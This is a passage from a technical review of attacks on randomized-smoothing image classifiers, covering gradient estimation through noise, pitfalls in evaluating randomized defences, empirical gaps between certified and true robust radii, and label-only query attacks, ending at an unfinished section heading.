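The base classifier assigns a label to each noisy copy of the input. A tiny change to the input almost never changes that label, so the gradient of a single vote is zero nearly everywhere, and so is the gradient of the average over a thousand votes. The exact vote share pA changes smoothly with the input, but backpropagation, which computes gradients through a network, cannot recover the gradient of pA from sampled labels.

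Attackers get round this by going back one stage in the network. Before it picks a label, a network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Let F(z) be the probability that the network gives the correct class on an image z. It changes gradually with z, and so does its average over the noise,

G(x) = E[F(x + ε)], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

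Delattre and colleagues call the classifier that uses these averages the soft smoothed classifier, and the classifier that uses the majority vote the hard smoothed classifier. Salman and colleagues attacked the soft version and found that the resulting perturbations also fool the hard one.

The average probability and the majority vote can give different predictions. For example, with two classes, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 45% of the noisy copies and 0.45 on the rest, the average is 0.69, so the soft classifier is right, but the correct class loses the vote 55 to 45. If the probabilities are instead 0.55 on 60% of the copies and 0.01 on the rest, the average is only 0.33 but the correct class wins the vote, so an attacker who has fooled the soft classifier still has to check the vote.

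Multiplying the logits by a constant β before the softmax brings the averages closer to the vote shares. Salman and colleagues note that as β grows, the ideal solution should improve but the optimisation gets harder, because the function becomes more like the vote and loses its useful gradient. They used β = 1, the network's own softmax, and left open whether another value would make a stronger attack.

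### Average of the losses, or loss of the average

The usual loss is −log F, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With noise, there are two ways to use it. Cohen and colleagues, following Li, Chen, Wang and Carin's 2018 attack, compute the loss on each noisy copy and maximise the average:

E[−log F(x + δ + ε)].

Salman and colleagues average the probabilities first and then take the loss, an attack they call SmoothAdv:

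−log E[F(x + δ + ε)].

The order matters because the logarithm makes a copy's loss grow without limit as the correct class's probability approaches zero. For example, if the correct class has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 on two noisy copies, the network classifies the first copy correctly and misclassifies the second. The table shows how fast each objective rises as the attack lowers the correct class's logit on one copy.

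| Objective | Copy at 0.9 | Copy at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the losses | 0.050 | 0.495 |
| Loss of the averaged prediction | 0.099 | 0.011 |

Averaging the losses gives the misclassified copy 9.9 times as much weight as the correct one, while taking the loss of the averaged prediction gives the correct copy 9.1 times as much weight. These ratios come from the slope of the softmax, since lowering the logit reduces a probability p at a rate of p(1 − p). Taking the logarithm of each copy's probability separately divides this rate by p, leaving a weight of 1 − p. Taking the logarithm of the average divides both copies' rates by the same number, so the weights stay proportional to p(1 − p).

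Attacking the second copy does little to help the attacker because the network already misclassifies it. Lowering the correct class's logit by 1 on that copy raises the average of the losses by 0.50 but cuts the average probability only from 0.455 to 0.452. The same change to the first copy raises the average of the losses by 0.08 but cuts the average probability to 0.389.

The first objective can even be higher for a perturbation that fails than for one that succeeds. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 60% of the copies and one in a million on the others, while a second gives it 0.4 on every copy. With two classes, only the second perturbation fools the smoothed classifier, because it makes every vote wrong. The average of the losses is 5.5 for the first perturbation and 0.9 for the second. The loss of the averaged prediction ranks them correctly, with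 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that their objective was not the attacker's real goal, which is for some other class to get at least as many votes as the correct one, and they left effective attacks on smoothing to others. Salman and colleagues describe the first objective as a search for an adversarial example of the base classifier that survives noise, and the second as a direct attack on the smoothed classifier. They call this distinction crucial in practice.

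### One attack, step by step

The loop is that of ordinary PGD, except that the gradient comes from noisy copies. With the second objective, each iteration runs as follows:

1. Draw m noise vectors ε₁, …, εₘ at the smoothed classifier's own noise level σ.
2. Run the network on the m images x + δ + εᵢ, average the correct class's probabilities and take the negative logarithm. Backpropagation then gives the gradient with respect to δ, which is −Σ∇F(x + δ + εᵢ) / ΣF(x + δ + εᵢ).
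3. Rescale this gradient to length 1, move δ a distance η along it, and project δ back into the ball if it has left.

For the first objective, step 2 averages the m separate loss gradients instead.

After T iterations, the attacker runs PREDICT on x + δ with fresh noise. The attack optimized δ on the earlier noise samples, so reusing them would overstate how often the attack succeeds.

The number of votes in this final test also affects the result. Salman and colleagues count an attacked image as correct only if PREDICT returns the right label without abstaining. With two classes and α = 0.001, the share of votes required for PREDICT to return an answer falls from 67% with 100 votes to about 55% with 1,000 and 50.5% with 100,000. With too few votes, empirical robust accuracy falls below what the ideal smoothed classifier would achieve. Salman and colleagues found that measured accuracy rose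 with more votes, and used 100,000 for their main results.

### Fresh noise or the same noise

Cohen and colleagues drew new noise vectors at every iteration. Salman and colleagues, in the training version of their attack, drew one set at the start and reused it at every step because they expected this to stabilise the attack.

Reusing the same noise at every step makes the objective a fixed function of δ. With fresh noise, the estimated gradient direction changes between steps even if δ hardly moves, and because every step has the same length, δ never fully converges. But with a fixed set of noise, the attack can overfit to those m samples. In the extreme case of one reused noise vector, the attack is ordinary PGD against the base classifier at a single noisy image, and the result may not work on any other noisy copy.

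A larger m reduces both problems. With m = 1, Salman and colleagues' attack did worse than ordinary PGD, which ignores the noise and attacks the base classifier. The attack became stronger as m rose, but they saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128.

### The bias from using few samples

The estimate in step 2 is called a plug-in estimate because it replaces the exact average in the formula with a sample average. It is biased, meaning that it differs from the true loss on average. In this case it is too high, because the loss uses the logarithm of the average probability, and a sample average that is too low raises the loss more than one that is too high by the same amount lowers it.

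Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on half of all noisy copies and 0.01 on the other half. The exact loss of the averaged prediction is 0.79. The plug-in estimate averages 2.36 with one sample (m = 1), 1.57 with two, 0.85 with ten and 0.79 with 128. The one-sample figure equals the average of the individual losses, because the logarithm is taken of a single prediction. SmoothAdv with one fresh sample per step is therefore the same as the attack of Cohen and colleagues with one sample per step, and its objective approaches the intended one only as m grows.

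The bias harms a PGD-L2 attack less than one would expect from these numbers. In the gradient formula, the sum of probabilities in the denominator changes only the gradient's length, which step 3 discards. The remaining sum of the gradients ∇F, with the minus sign, points on average in the right direction for lowering G. The rescaling brings back some distortion when m is small, because a draw of badly misclassified copies has a very small gradient but moves δ as far as any other draw.

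### A gradient from outputs alone

Stein's lemma, a 1981 result about averages over Gaussian noise, gives a different estimate. It expresses the gradient of G without using any gradient of the network:

∇G(x) = E[(ε/σ²) F(x + ε)].

Each noise vector is weighted by the correct class's probability at the point where it lands, so the weighted average points toward higher probability for that class. Averaging over m samples gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient using only the network's outputs. This works even if F is replaced by votes of 1 and 0, so an attacker could use it directly on the hard smoothed classifier.

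Salman and colleagues found the attack quite weak and suspected that the estimate varies too much from draw to draw. A calculation supports them. In the most favourable case, where the base classifier is a half-space whose boundary passes through the input, the gradient of the vote share has length 0.4/σ. Each vote for the correct class contributes a vector of length about √d/σ to the estimate, where d is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, this length is about 55/σ, and nearly all of the vector points in irrelevant directions.

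Averaging over m samples shrinks the irrelevant part of the estimate only by a factor of √m. Shrinking it to the length of the true gradient takes about πd samples per step, where d is the input dimension. That is about 9,700 samples for CIFAR-10 and 470,000 for a 224 by 224 colour image. With 128 samples on CIFAR-10, the estimate typically points about 83 degrees away from the true gradient, which is hardly better than a random direction. Backpropagation avoids this problem because each sampled gradient already contains the network's slope in all d directions at one noisy copy of the input.

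### The settings in the 2019 experiments

| Setting | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed classifier | ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, σ from 0.12 to 1.0 |
| Objective | Average of the losses | Loss of the averaged prediction |
| Iterations (T) | 20 | 20 |
| Step size (η) | 0.1 | 2r/T, or 0.1r |
| Noise samples per iteration (m) | 1,000 | 1 to 128 |
| Gradient computations per image | 20,000 | Up to 2,560 |

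The second column describes Salman and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 models that Cohen and colleagues had already trained. Salman and colleagues also used the attack during training to produce more robust models. At 128 samples, the final run of PREDICT needs about 39 times as many forward passes as the attack, but no backpropagation.

A step size of 2r/T lets δ travel a total distance of 2r, enough to reach the edge of the ball and then move along it. Cohen and colleagues instead used a fixed step of 0.1, for a total distance of 2.0, and attacked each image at up to twice its certified radius, so δ had less room to move along the edge when the radius was larger. They set α to 0.01 for this experiment, which puts the largest certifiable radius at about 0.98 with the usual 100,000 votes. At twice that radius, δ has to move almost straight out from the centre to reach the edge. Their attack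 did change some predictions beyond the certified radius, but it had little room to change direction for the images with the largest radii.

Salman and colleagues also adapted an attack called DDN (decoupled direction and norm), which searches for the smallest perturbation that works instead of the highest loss within a fixed ball. The size of that perturbation can be compared directly with the image's certified radius.

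### How a weak attack can pass for a strong defence

Too few noise samples are the most obvious cause. Researchers who test randomised defences call gradient averaging "expectation over transformation", or EOT. In *DRIFT* (2025), raising the number of samples per step from 5 to 20 lowered the robust accuracy of a randomised defence based on image filtering by 5.8 percentage points at the smallest L∞ budget (1/255) and by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, 6.3 of those points came from the increase from 10 to 20 samples. Accuracy was still falling at 20 samples, so even that figure probably overstates the defence's robustness. Smoothing is a different defence, and 128 samples seemed enough for the CIFAR-10 models of 2019, but larger images or other base classifiers may need more.

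The gradient may also contain errors that more samples cannot fix. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-examined BaRT, a defence that applies a barrage of random image transformations and whose reported robust accuracy was 24 times that of adversarial training. Some of the transformations have no gradient, so earlier tests had used an approximation. It was ineffective and made BaRT look much more robust than it was under exact gradients. The same risk arises for a smoothed classifier with a denoiser in front of it if the attacker backpropagates through the classifier but skips or approximates the denoiser, because the attack then targets a different function.

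*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that even EOT is insufficient against defences that clean an image with a diffusion model. Such a defence uses one random draw when it classifies an image, while the attack averages over other draws. The paper therefore regards EOT as a transfer attack, which builds a perturbation on one model and tries it on another. Perturbations made under different draws had a mean correlation of only 0.08.

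This objection is much weaker against smoothing. A smoothed classifier's answer depends on the whole noise distribution, so the average over draws is the attack's actual target. The low correlation is still a reason not to fit a perturbation to one noise vector.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to repeated attempts, and that defences often don't need it to stay robust. PREDICT is random, even though the ideal smoothed classifier is not, and each run may return the wrong class with a probability of up to α. At α = 0.001, a thousand attempts on the same image produce at least one wrong answer with a probability of up to 63%. An evaluator who counts an attack as successful if any of many runs returns the wrong class is measuring this sampling error rather than a weakness in the smoothed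 classifier.

Some comparisons between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack cannot fail. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) attacked a smoothed detector of malicious network traffic with perturbations built on a substitute model. It measured certified accuracy on all inputs, but accuracy under attack only on inputs that the detector originally classified correctly, so an attack that did nothing would leave accuracy at 100% and pass the comparison. Accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy in every case, and the paper presents this as a sign that the certificates are consistent with the attacks.

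The attack also had an L∞ budget, while the certificates were for L2 distances of the same numerical value. The paper points out both mismatches and calls the result a consistency check, but it attributes a margin of up to 30 percentage points to certifying with only 200 votes. Using few votes does shrink certified radii, but the weak attack and the different denominators could also explain much of the margin.

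### Checks on the attack

An attack limited to the certified radius should not change the smoothed classifier's label, except on the rare images whose certificates are wrong. At α = 0.001, there are on average at most ten such images among 10,000 certified ones. More confirmed label changes than this mean that there is an error in the certificates or the code. Pixel scaling is a common source of such errors. Many networks first divide CIFAR-10 pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a perturbation of norm 1 on the rescaled image has a norm of about 0.2 on the original. Cohen and colleagues added the noise before this rescaling to keep their radii in the original units.

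Abstentions inside the certified radius are not violations. In the earlier example with 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the theorem guarantees the correct class only about 54.6% of the votes for a perturbation at 95% of the certified radius. If the share fell that far, PREDICT would abstain about 99% of the time with 100 votes, and almost never with 100,000. An attack that does nothing would also find no violations inside the radius, so passing this check is little evidence that the attack is strong.

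To check that the attack works, an evaluator needs cases where the true radius is known. With a linear base classifier, the certified radius equals the true radius, so a working attack should succeed just beyond it. A slab-shaped decision region is a harder test. The vote share is flat at the slab's centre, so the true gradient is zero for an attack that starts there at δ = 0. The attack has to start from a random offset, and should then succeed once its budget exceeds the true radius.

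*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) collects checks for attacks on any defence, with the warning that its list is neither necessary nor sufficient and that nobody should follow it blindly. Several apply directly to smoothing:

- Fix the randomness to a single value and confirm that the attack then succeeds. If it still fails with one reused noise vector and a generous budget, the fault lies in the loss, the step size or the gradient code, and more noise samples won't help.
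- Double the number of iterations and confirm that the success rate no longer rises. For a smoothed classifier, the number of noise samples needs the same test.
- Raise the budget until accuracy falls to the level of random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. A curve that levels off earlier points to a broken attack.
- Compare the attack with at least 10,000 random perturbations of the same norm, and with attacks that use no gradients. The white-box attack should beat them all.

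Outperforming random perturbations is a very easy test for a gradient attack on a smoothed classifier. Averaged over directions, adding a random perturbation of norm 1 to a CIFAR-10 image has almost the same effect as raising the noise level from 0.25 to 0.2507. An attack that fails this test is certainly broken, but passing it does not show that the attack is strong.

The same checklist includes reporting results for each image. If one attack leaves 60% of images correctly classified and another leaves 62%, the upper bound on robust accuracy is the share that survive both, which could be far below 60%. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class can fool the classifier on additional images, because the vote flips only when a single wrong class catches up with the correct one.

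### Practice and standards since 2025

Recent papers on randomised defences use similar tests but don't always interpret the results the same way. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a randomised CIFAR-10 classifier with EOT and the random-defence version of AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. It also uses PGD runs of 10 to 100 iterations, a gradient-free attack and a transfer attack. Accuracy kept falling as PGD iterations increased, which the paper interprets as a sign that the gradients are informative. That is reasonable, but by the 2019 checklist it also means the attack had not converged, so a longer run would probably have lowered accuracy further.

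No formal standard for testing randomised defences appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The closest is a draft by the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3). Voting on the draft has closed, but ISO still lists it as under development. Its short clause on adversarial robustness proposes measuring the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation. The possible methods it names include PGD and the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a one-step attack that the 2019 checklist says evaluators should never use alone. The clause does not set the number of iterations, restarts or noise samples, and it has no rule for classifiers that add noise to their inputs.

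## What white-box attacks found beyond the certified radius

A certified radius R rules out successful attacks at distances below R, except in the rare case that the certificate is wrong. Researchers attack the same image at larger distances to find out how far R falls short of the true robust radius. If an attack succeeds within 2R, the true radius is at most 2R. If it fails, the true radius may be larger than 2R, or the attack may have missed a perturbation that works within 2R.

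### Attacks at 1.5 and 2 times the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues used PGD-L2 to attack a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, and set each image's attack budget as a multiple of its certified radius R. They computed R by running CERTIFY with α = 0.01, and kept only the images that it classified correctly and certified. The attack changed the smoothed classifier's prediction for 17% of these images within 1.5R and for 53% within 2R.

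With a linear base classifier, a working attack would succeed on every image at 1.5R, and by a wide margin. For an image with R = 0.5, the original class would receive only 16% of the votes at a distance of 1.5R and 2% at 2R.

For at least 53% of the images, then, the true radius is at most twice the certified one, so the formula, the shortcut for pB and the sampling together reduce the radius by no more than half. For at least 17%, they reduce it by no more than a third. The median ratio of true to certified radius in this sample is therefore at most 2, though 53% is only slightly more than half. The main ImageNet experiments used 500 images, of which this classifier got about 67% right. If the attack used the same images, the standard error on the 53% is nearly three percentage points.

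The other 47% are harder to interpret. Their decision regions may curve around them, as in the slab and the ball, so that the formula understates the radius. Sampling can also make the certified radius too small. At σ = 0.25, an image 2.0 away from a flat boundary gets unanimous votes, but 100,000 votes at α = 0.01 can certify a radius R of at most 0.98, so no attack within 2R can reach the boundary. Alternatively, the attack may have missed a perturbation that would have worked. This is plausible because the attack maximised the average of the losses, and Salman and colleagues later described attacks with that objective as ineffective.

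A stronger attack could shrink the 47%, but no attack can prove that a certificate is loose. Proving that requires a larger sound certificate for the same classifier, which double sampling provides. On ImageNet, it raised the share of images certified at r = 2.0 from 13.7% to 18.7%, so the standard radius was too small for about 5% of images.

Cohen and colleagues did not break down their two success rates by certified radius, so their results also don't show how success varied with the size of the radius. In the slab, the ratio of true to certified radius is largest where the certified radius is smallest, so one might expect attacks at 2R to fail most often on images that the classifier barely gets right. Images with large radii posed a different problem for this attack, which could change direction very little on its way to the edge of a large ball.

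### Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10

Salman and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models at fixed radii. As they raised the number of noise samples per gradient from 1 to 128, accuracy under attack fell towards certified accuracy, levelling off at 128 samples.

Part of the gap measured with few noise samples therefore came from the weakness of the attack. The levelling-off suggests that more samples would not strengthen the attack much, but more steps, several restarts or a different loss might still lower accuracy further.

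Salman and colleagues plotted accuracy under attack as curves but did not tabulate the values. They did tabulate the certified accuracy of the more robust models they trained, which they note is higher than the 2019 models' accuracy under attack. These certified accuracies are therefore upper limits on the 2019 models' attack curves, which limits the size of the gap. All figures in the table are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images, except for the last column, which is in percentage points.

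| Radius r | Certified accuracy of the 2019 models | Upper limit on their accuracy under attack | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 48 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 | 16 |
| 1.25 | 17 | 33 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 29 | 16 |
| 1.75 | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 18 | 11 |
| 2.25 | 4 | 16 | 12 |

(At r = 1.5, Cohen and colleagues' own results give a certified accuracy of 14%.)

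The gap is thus less than 16 percentage points at every radius listed, but it could still be large in relative terms. At r = 2.0, certified accuracy is 7%, and the limit allows up to two and a half times as many images to survive the attack as are certified.

Both curves take the best of four noise levels at each radius, so the gap for an individual model can be much wider than these. The model with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of zero at r = 1.0 because 100,000 votes can't certify a radius above 0.95. If it withstands the attack on 30% of the images at that distance, its gap is 30 percentage points.

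The table also allows a rough version of the 2R test. The σ = 0.50 model certifies 43% of images at r = 0.5, but fewer than 38% survive the attack at r = 1.0. At least 5% of all test images therefore have a certified radius of 0.5 or more and a true radius below 1.0. That is about one in nine of the certified images, a much weaker result than the 53% on ImageNet. Accuracy curves don't track individual images, so the one-in-nine figure is only a minimum.

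### How the number of votes changes the result

Accuracy under attack also rises with the number of votes in PREDICT, because more votes mean fewer abstentions, and Salman and colleagues counted every abstention as an error. Too few votes can make the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy look smaller than it is, and can even make accuracy under attack the lower of the two. In the worst case, where the base classifier is a half-space, an attacker can make PREDICT abstain about half the time (at α = 0.001) with a perturbation smaller than the certified radius by 0.44σ with 100 votes, 0.13σ with 1,000 and 0.013σ with 100,000. For an image with R = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of size 0.28 is enough with 100 votes, although the smoothed classifier's true prediction would still be correct there.

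Abstentions by CERTIFY widen the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. CERTIFY gives no radius unless the top class has more than half of the votes, whereas PREDICT only needs the top class to lead the runner-up clearly. The 2019 models with the best certified accuracy at r = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 left 8.0%, 15.2% and 29.5% of test images without a certificate. PREDICT may still label some of these images correctly, and each one that stays correct under attack adds to the gap. The models that Salman and colleagues trained abstained on only 1.7%, 3.3% and 5.8% of images at the same radii.

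### Searching for the smallest perturbation

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest successful perturbation of each image and compared its size with the image's certified radius, whereas an attack at a fixed radius only shows whether a successful perturbation of that size exists. They trained smoothed ResNet-18 networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. An attack counted as successful only if the new class led by a statistically clear margin, so abstentions did not count.

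The study tested the smoothed classifiers against four existing attacks (PGD, AutoAttack, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool) and one of its own, which uses certificates to guide the search. Carlini-Wagner minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for leaving the label unchanged. DeepFool treats nearby decision boundaries as flat and moves to the closest one.

A certificate helps the search for adversarial examples in two ways. Where the classifier gives the correct label, no step shorter than the certified radius can change it, so the search can take a longer one. Once the classifier gives a wrong label, the search can move back towards the original image by the certified radius at that point without losing the wrong label. This second stage produces the small perturbations. It keeps the first wrong class it finds, even if another is closer to the original, so the result is only an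 upper bound on the true radius.

Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, had already used the second idea to rate attacks on smoothed classifiers. They measured the strength of an adversarial example by the certified radius around it, R_adv. The ball around the original image and the ball around the adversarial one have different labels, so they can't overlap. For an adversarial example at distance ‖δ‖, this gives

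R ≤ true robust radius ≤ ‖δ‖ − R_adv.

Suppose an image has a certified radius of 0.5, and an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 1.2 whose own certified radius is 0.3. The true radius is then between 0.5 and 0.9. Without the second certificate, the upper limit would be 1.2.

The table shows Cullen and colleagues' results at σ = 0.5. Success rates are percentages of correctly classified images. The last two columns cover only successful attacks. The excess is the median percentage by which the perturbation's norm exceeds the image's certified radius.

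| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median norm | Excess over R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Certificate-guided | 90% | 2.02 | 82% |
| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 96% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 93% | 5.46 | 364% |
| MNIST | AutoAttack | 92% | 5.44 | 393% |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 9% | 14.43 | 2,417% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certificate-guided | 91% | 0.83 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 98% | 3.13 | 432% |
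| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 94% | 4.00 | 493% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 88% | 2.44 | 504% |
| ImageNet | Certificate-guided | 63% | 1.14 | 127% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 53% | 33.22 | 4,747% |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 56% | 2.89 | 654% |

Among images where an attack succeeded, the guided attack found the smallest perturbation for 73% on MNIST, 87% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on ImageNet. The ImageNet comparison did not include AutoAttack. The guided attack was also faster than PGD, taking a median of 4.5 seconds per ImageNet image compared with 51 seconds for PGD.

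On CIFAR-10, the guided attack succeeded on 91% of the correctly classified images, and half of its successes were within 1.56 times the certified radius R. So the true radius is at most 1.56R for about 45% of these images. On MNIST, it is at most 1.82R for 45% of the images.

The ImageNet results are weaker. By the same reasoning, the true radius is proven to be at most 2.27R for only about 31% of the images. The 2019 attack had already shown that it was at most 2R for 53% of its images. The two experiments used different networks, noise levels and values of α, so the results don't show which attack is stronger. But the 2024 figures aren't evidence that the ImageNet certificates are especially loose, because the simpler 2019 attack found adversarial examples closer to the certified radius on a similar problem.

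Cullen and colleagues write that earlier work had barely examined test-time attacks on certified models and that Cohen and colleagues gave no quantitative results, although the 17% and 53% figures come from Cohen and colleagues' paper. The overview of existing attacks by Cullen and colleagues also lists the work of Salman and colleagues only as a training method, but that work includes attacks on trained models with up to 128 noise samples per step.

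### What the comparison of attacks leaves open

The median norms in the table cover different images, because each attack succeeded on a different subset. This matters most on ImageNet, where PGD succeeded on 82% of the images and the guided attack on 63%. If the guided attack failed mainly on the more robust images, that alone would lower its median. At σ = 1.0 the success rates differ more, at 91% for PGD and 52% for the guided attack.

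Tuning also differed between attacks. Cullen and colleagues tried many settings for PGD, Carlini-Wagner and their own attack, and chose the one with the smallest median excess among those with a success rate above 90%. If none reached 90%, they chose the setting with the highest success rate. They meant to tune each attack on 500 images, but PGD and Carlini-Wagner required so much computation on ImageNet that they used only 50 for those two.

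AutoAttack and DeepFool were not tuned in this way. AutoAttack requires the user to set a norm budget and looks for any error within it, so a large budget tends to produce large perturbations even if the boundary is close. Its median norm of 4.00 on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how close the nearest error is. The Carlini-Wagner result on ImageNet is suspicious for a different reason. That attack is supposed to minimise the norm, yet its median was 29 times that of the guided attack, so it probably had not converged.

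Cullen and colleagues' results also don't show how much of the guided attack's advantage comes from certificates and how much from shrinking the perturbation after the attack succeeds. PGD in this experiment took fixed-length steps and had no second stage that moved a successful example back towards the original image. Any attack could do this with a binary search along the line between the two images, using only the classifier's labels. A fair test would add that search to PGD.

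Some of the reported excess may also come from certifying averaged probabilities instead of votes. To obtain gradients, Cullen and colleagues replaced the base classifier's vote with a Gumbel softmax, a randomised approximation that can be differentiated. When the approximation is close, it picks each class about as often as the network's own probabilities indicate. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on every noisy copy, that class gets 100% of the votes, but the Gumbel softmax picks it only about 90% of the time. The Gumbel version's certified radius is then about 1.28σ even with unlimited samples, whereas 100,000 unanimous votes would certify 3.81σ.

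Small certified radii also inflate the percentages. Cullen and colleagues found that the excess grew as the top class's share fell, and suggested that better certificates were possible for such images. The slab has the same pattern, so that explanation may be right. But an attack that always overshoots the boundary by 0.1 would also produce this pattern, because the excess would be 10% for R = 1.0 and 200% for R = 0.05.

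The percentage excess over the certified radius can be misleading. In an additional experiment, Cullen and colleagues attacked a deeper CIFAR-10 network trained with MACER, a method that rewards large certified radii during training. At σ = 0.25 their attack succeeded on every image with a median norm of 0.83, yet the median excess was 2,308%. The excess was this large because the certified radii were more than ten times smaller than those of the other models, not because the attack had become worse. Cullen and colleagues say MACER should raise the average radius by 10 to 20%, so something probably went wrong in training or certification. The excess alone can't show whether the radii were loose or the attack missed much closer errors.

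The effect of noise is equally uncertain. When σ increased from 0.5 to 1.0, the guided attack's median excess rose from 82% to 90% on MNIST and from 127% to 157% on ImageNet, but stayed at 56% on CIFAR-10. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as certificates becoming looser with more noise. But the attack's success rate on ImageNet also fell, from 63% to 52%, so the excess there may have grown because the attack worked less well.

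### Would secrecy make the certificates safer?

Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep certificates confidential, because a published radius helps an attacker find smaller perturbations, which are harder to detect. Hiding only the radius would not be enough, because anyone who knows σ and the vote shares can calculate it. Hiding σ would not be enough either, because in some of their tests the attack still found smaller perturbations than other attacks did, even with an estimate of σ that was 50% too high. They recommend releasing only the predicted class, which they expect to make attacks harder but not prevent them.

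The recommendation to withhold certificates can't help against the attacker in the same experiments, who has the model and can compute the certificate for any image by adding noise and counting the votes. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) already did this for networks that assign a class to each pixel. It computes the radii by smoothing the target network itself, so it needs no published certificates.

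Keeping radii secret could matter against an attacker who has no copy of the model and sends images to an online service. A service that returned a radius with every answer would reveal the distance information that guides the search. A single published radius for the clean image would help the attacker much less, since the guided attack uses certificates at every point it visits. The 2024 experiments all gave the attacker gradients, so they don't show how much a published radius helps someone who sees only outputs. Cullen and colleagues left the effectiveness of secrecy to future work.

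They also overstate the danger when they call the security of certificates "illusory if the attacker knows (or can reconstruct) the robustness certificate". The theorem doesn't depend on secrecy, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explicitly assumes an attacker who knows the architecture, the weights and the clean image. The attacker must not be able to control the final classification or know its noise in advance, but fresh noise for each query is enough, so the operator needs no permanent secret. Publishing the certificate doesn't help an attacker inside the certified radius, which is the only region the guarantee covers.

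A more practical concern is that users may misunderstand a certificate on an incoming image. Cullen and colleagues point out that an adversarial example can have a certificate too, so a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already altered the image. An operator can deal with this by setting a minimum radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes the standard procedure, which is to certify the image as received and abstain if the certificate doesn't cover the largest perturbation the operator wants to resist.

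If the original image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the operator requires 0.5 on the received image, an attacker has to move the image at least 1.0 to get a wrong answer accepted, because the two certified balls cannot overlap. The typical guided attack on CIFAR-10 would fail this test. Its median norm of 0.83 and median excess of 56% correspond to a clean certified radius of about 0.53, which leaves at most 0.30 for the adversarial image. However, the operator also rejects every clean image with a radius below 0.5. In the 2019 CIFAR-10 results, the best model certified only 43% of images correctly at that radius.

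### Measurements since 2025

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how much of the gap is due to the attacks. Delattre and colleagues state that a notable gap remains, but they did not attack the smoothed classifier directly, so their experiment does not improve on the 53% for ImageNet or the 1.56R for CIFAR-10.

The margin of up to 30 percentage points in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* comes from a transfer attack, so it does not widen the range that the earlier white-box experiments suggest.

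Newer smoothed classifiers, especially those that first clean the noisy image with a diffusion model, seem not to have been tested image by image with white-box attacks. Their certified accuracies can't simply be combined with the attack results of 2019 or 2024, because a different base classifier changes the vote shares and the shape of the decision regions, and therefore both the certified radius R and the size ‖δ‖ of the perturbations that attacks find. A useful test would report the distribution of ‖δ‖/R over all correctly classified images, with failed attacks included as unknown values and images at the sampling ceiling listed separately.

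## What query-only and transfer attacks found

Query attacks send altered images to the model and read the labels it returns, while transfer attacks use perturbations made on a substitute model. Neither needs the target model's gradients. Smoothed classifiers have looked very robust against both, often making errors only when the perturbation is many times the certified radius. But a weak attack gives only a loose upper bound on the true robust radius.

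### Three attacks that see only labels

In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) ran query attacks on smoothed ImageNet classifiers, using 200 random validation images. Smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy by 3 percentage points at σ = 0.05 and by 12 points at σ = 0.15. Smoothing a second network, retrained on noisy images, lowered its accuracy by about 12 points at σ = 0.25. The classifier answered each query with the majority of 10, 50 or 100 votes, and an attack could make up to 2,000 queries per image.

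HopSkipJump starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original. It runs a binary search along the line between the two images to find a point on the decision boundary. It then queries the classifier with many slightly altered copies of that point and uses their labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It steps in that direction, searches back towards the original, and repeats. SurFree skips the estimate and relies on a geometric approximation of the boundary. RayS searches over directions from the original image. It was designed for the L∞ norm but also does well in L2.

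The perturbations had mean L2 norms across images of roughly 12 to 17 with RayS, 15 to 40 with SurFree and 20 to 50 with HopSkipJump, depending on the model. Maho and colleagues report that these norms are at least 30 times the certified radii. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation of norm 12 changes each colour value by about 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, while one of norm 0.4, a thirtieth as large, changes each by about a quarter of a level.

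### Adversarial examples for a random answer

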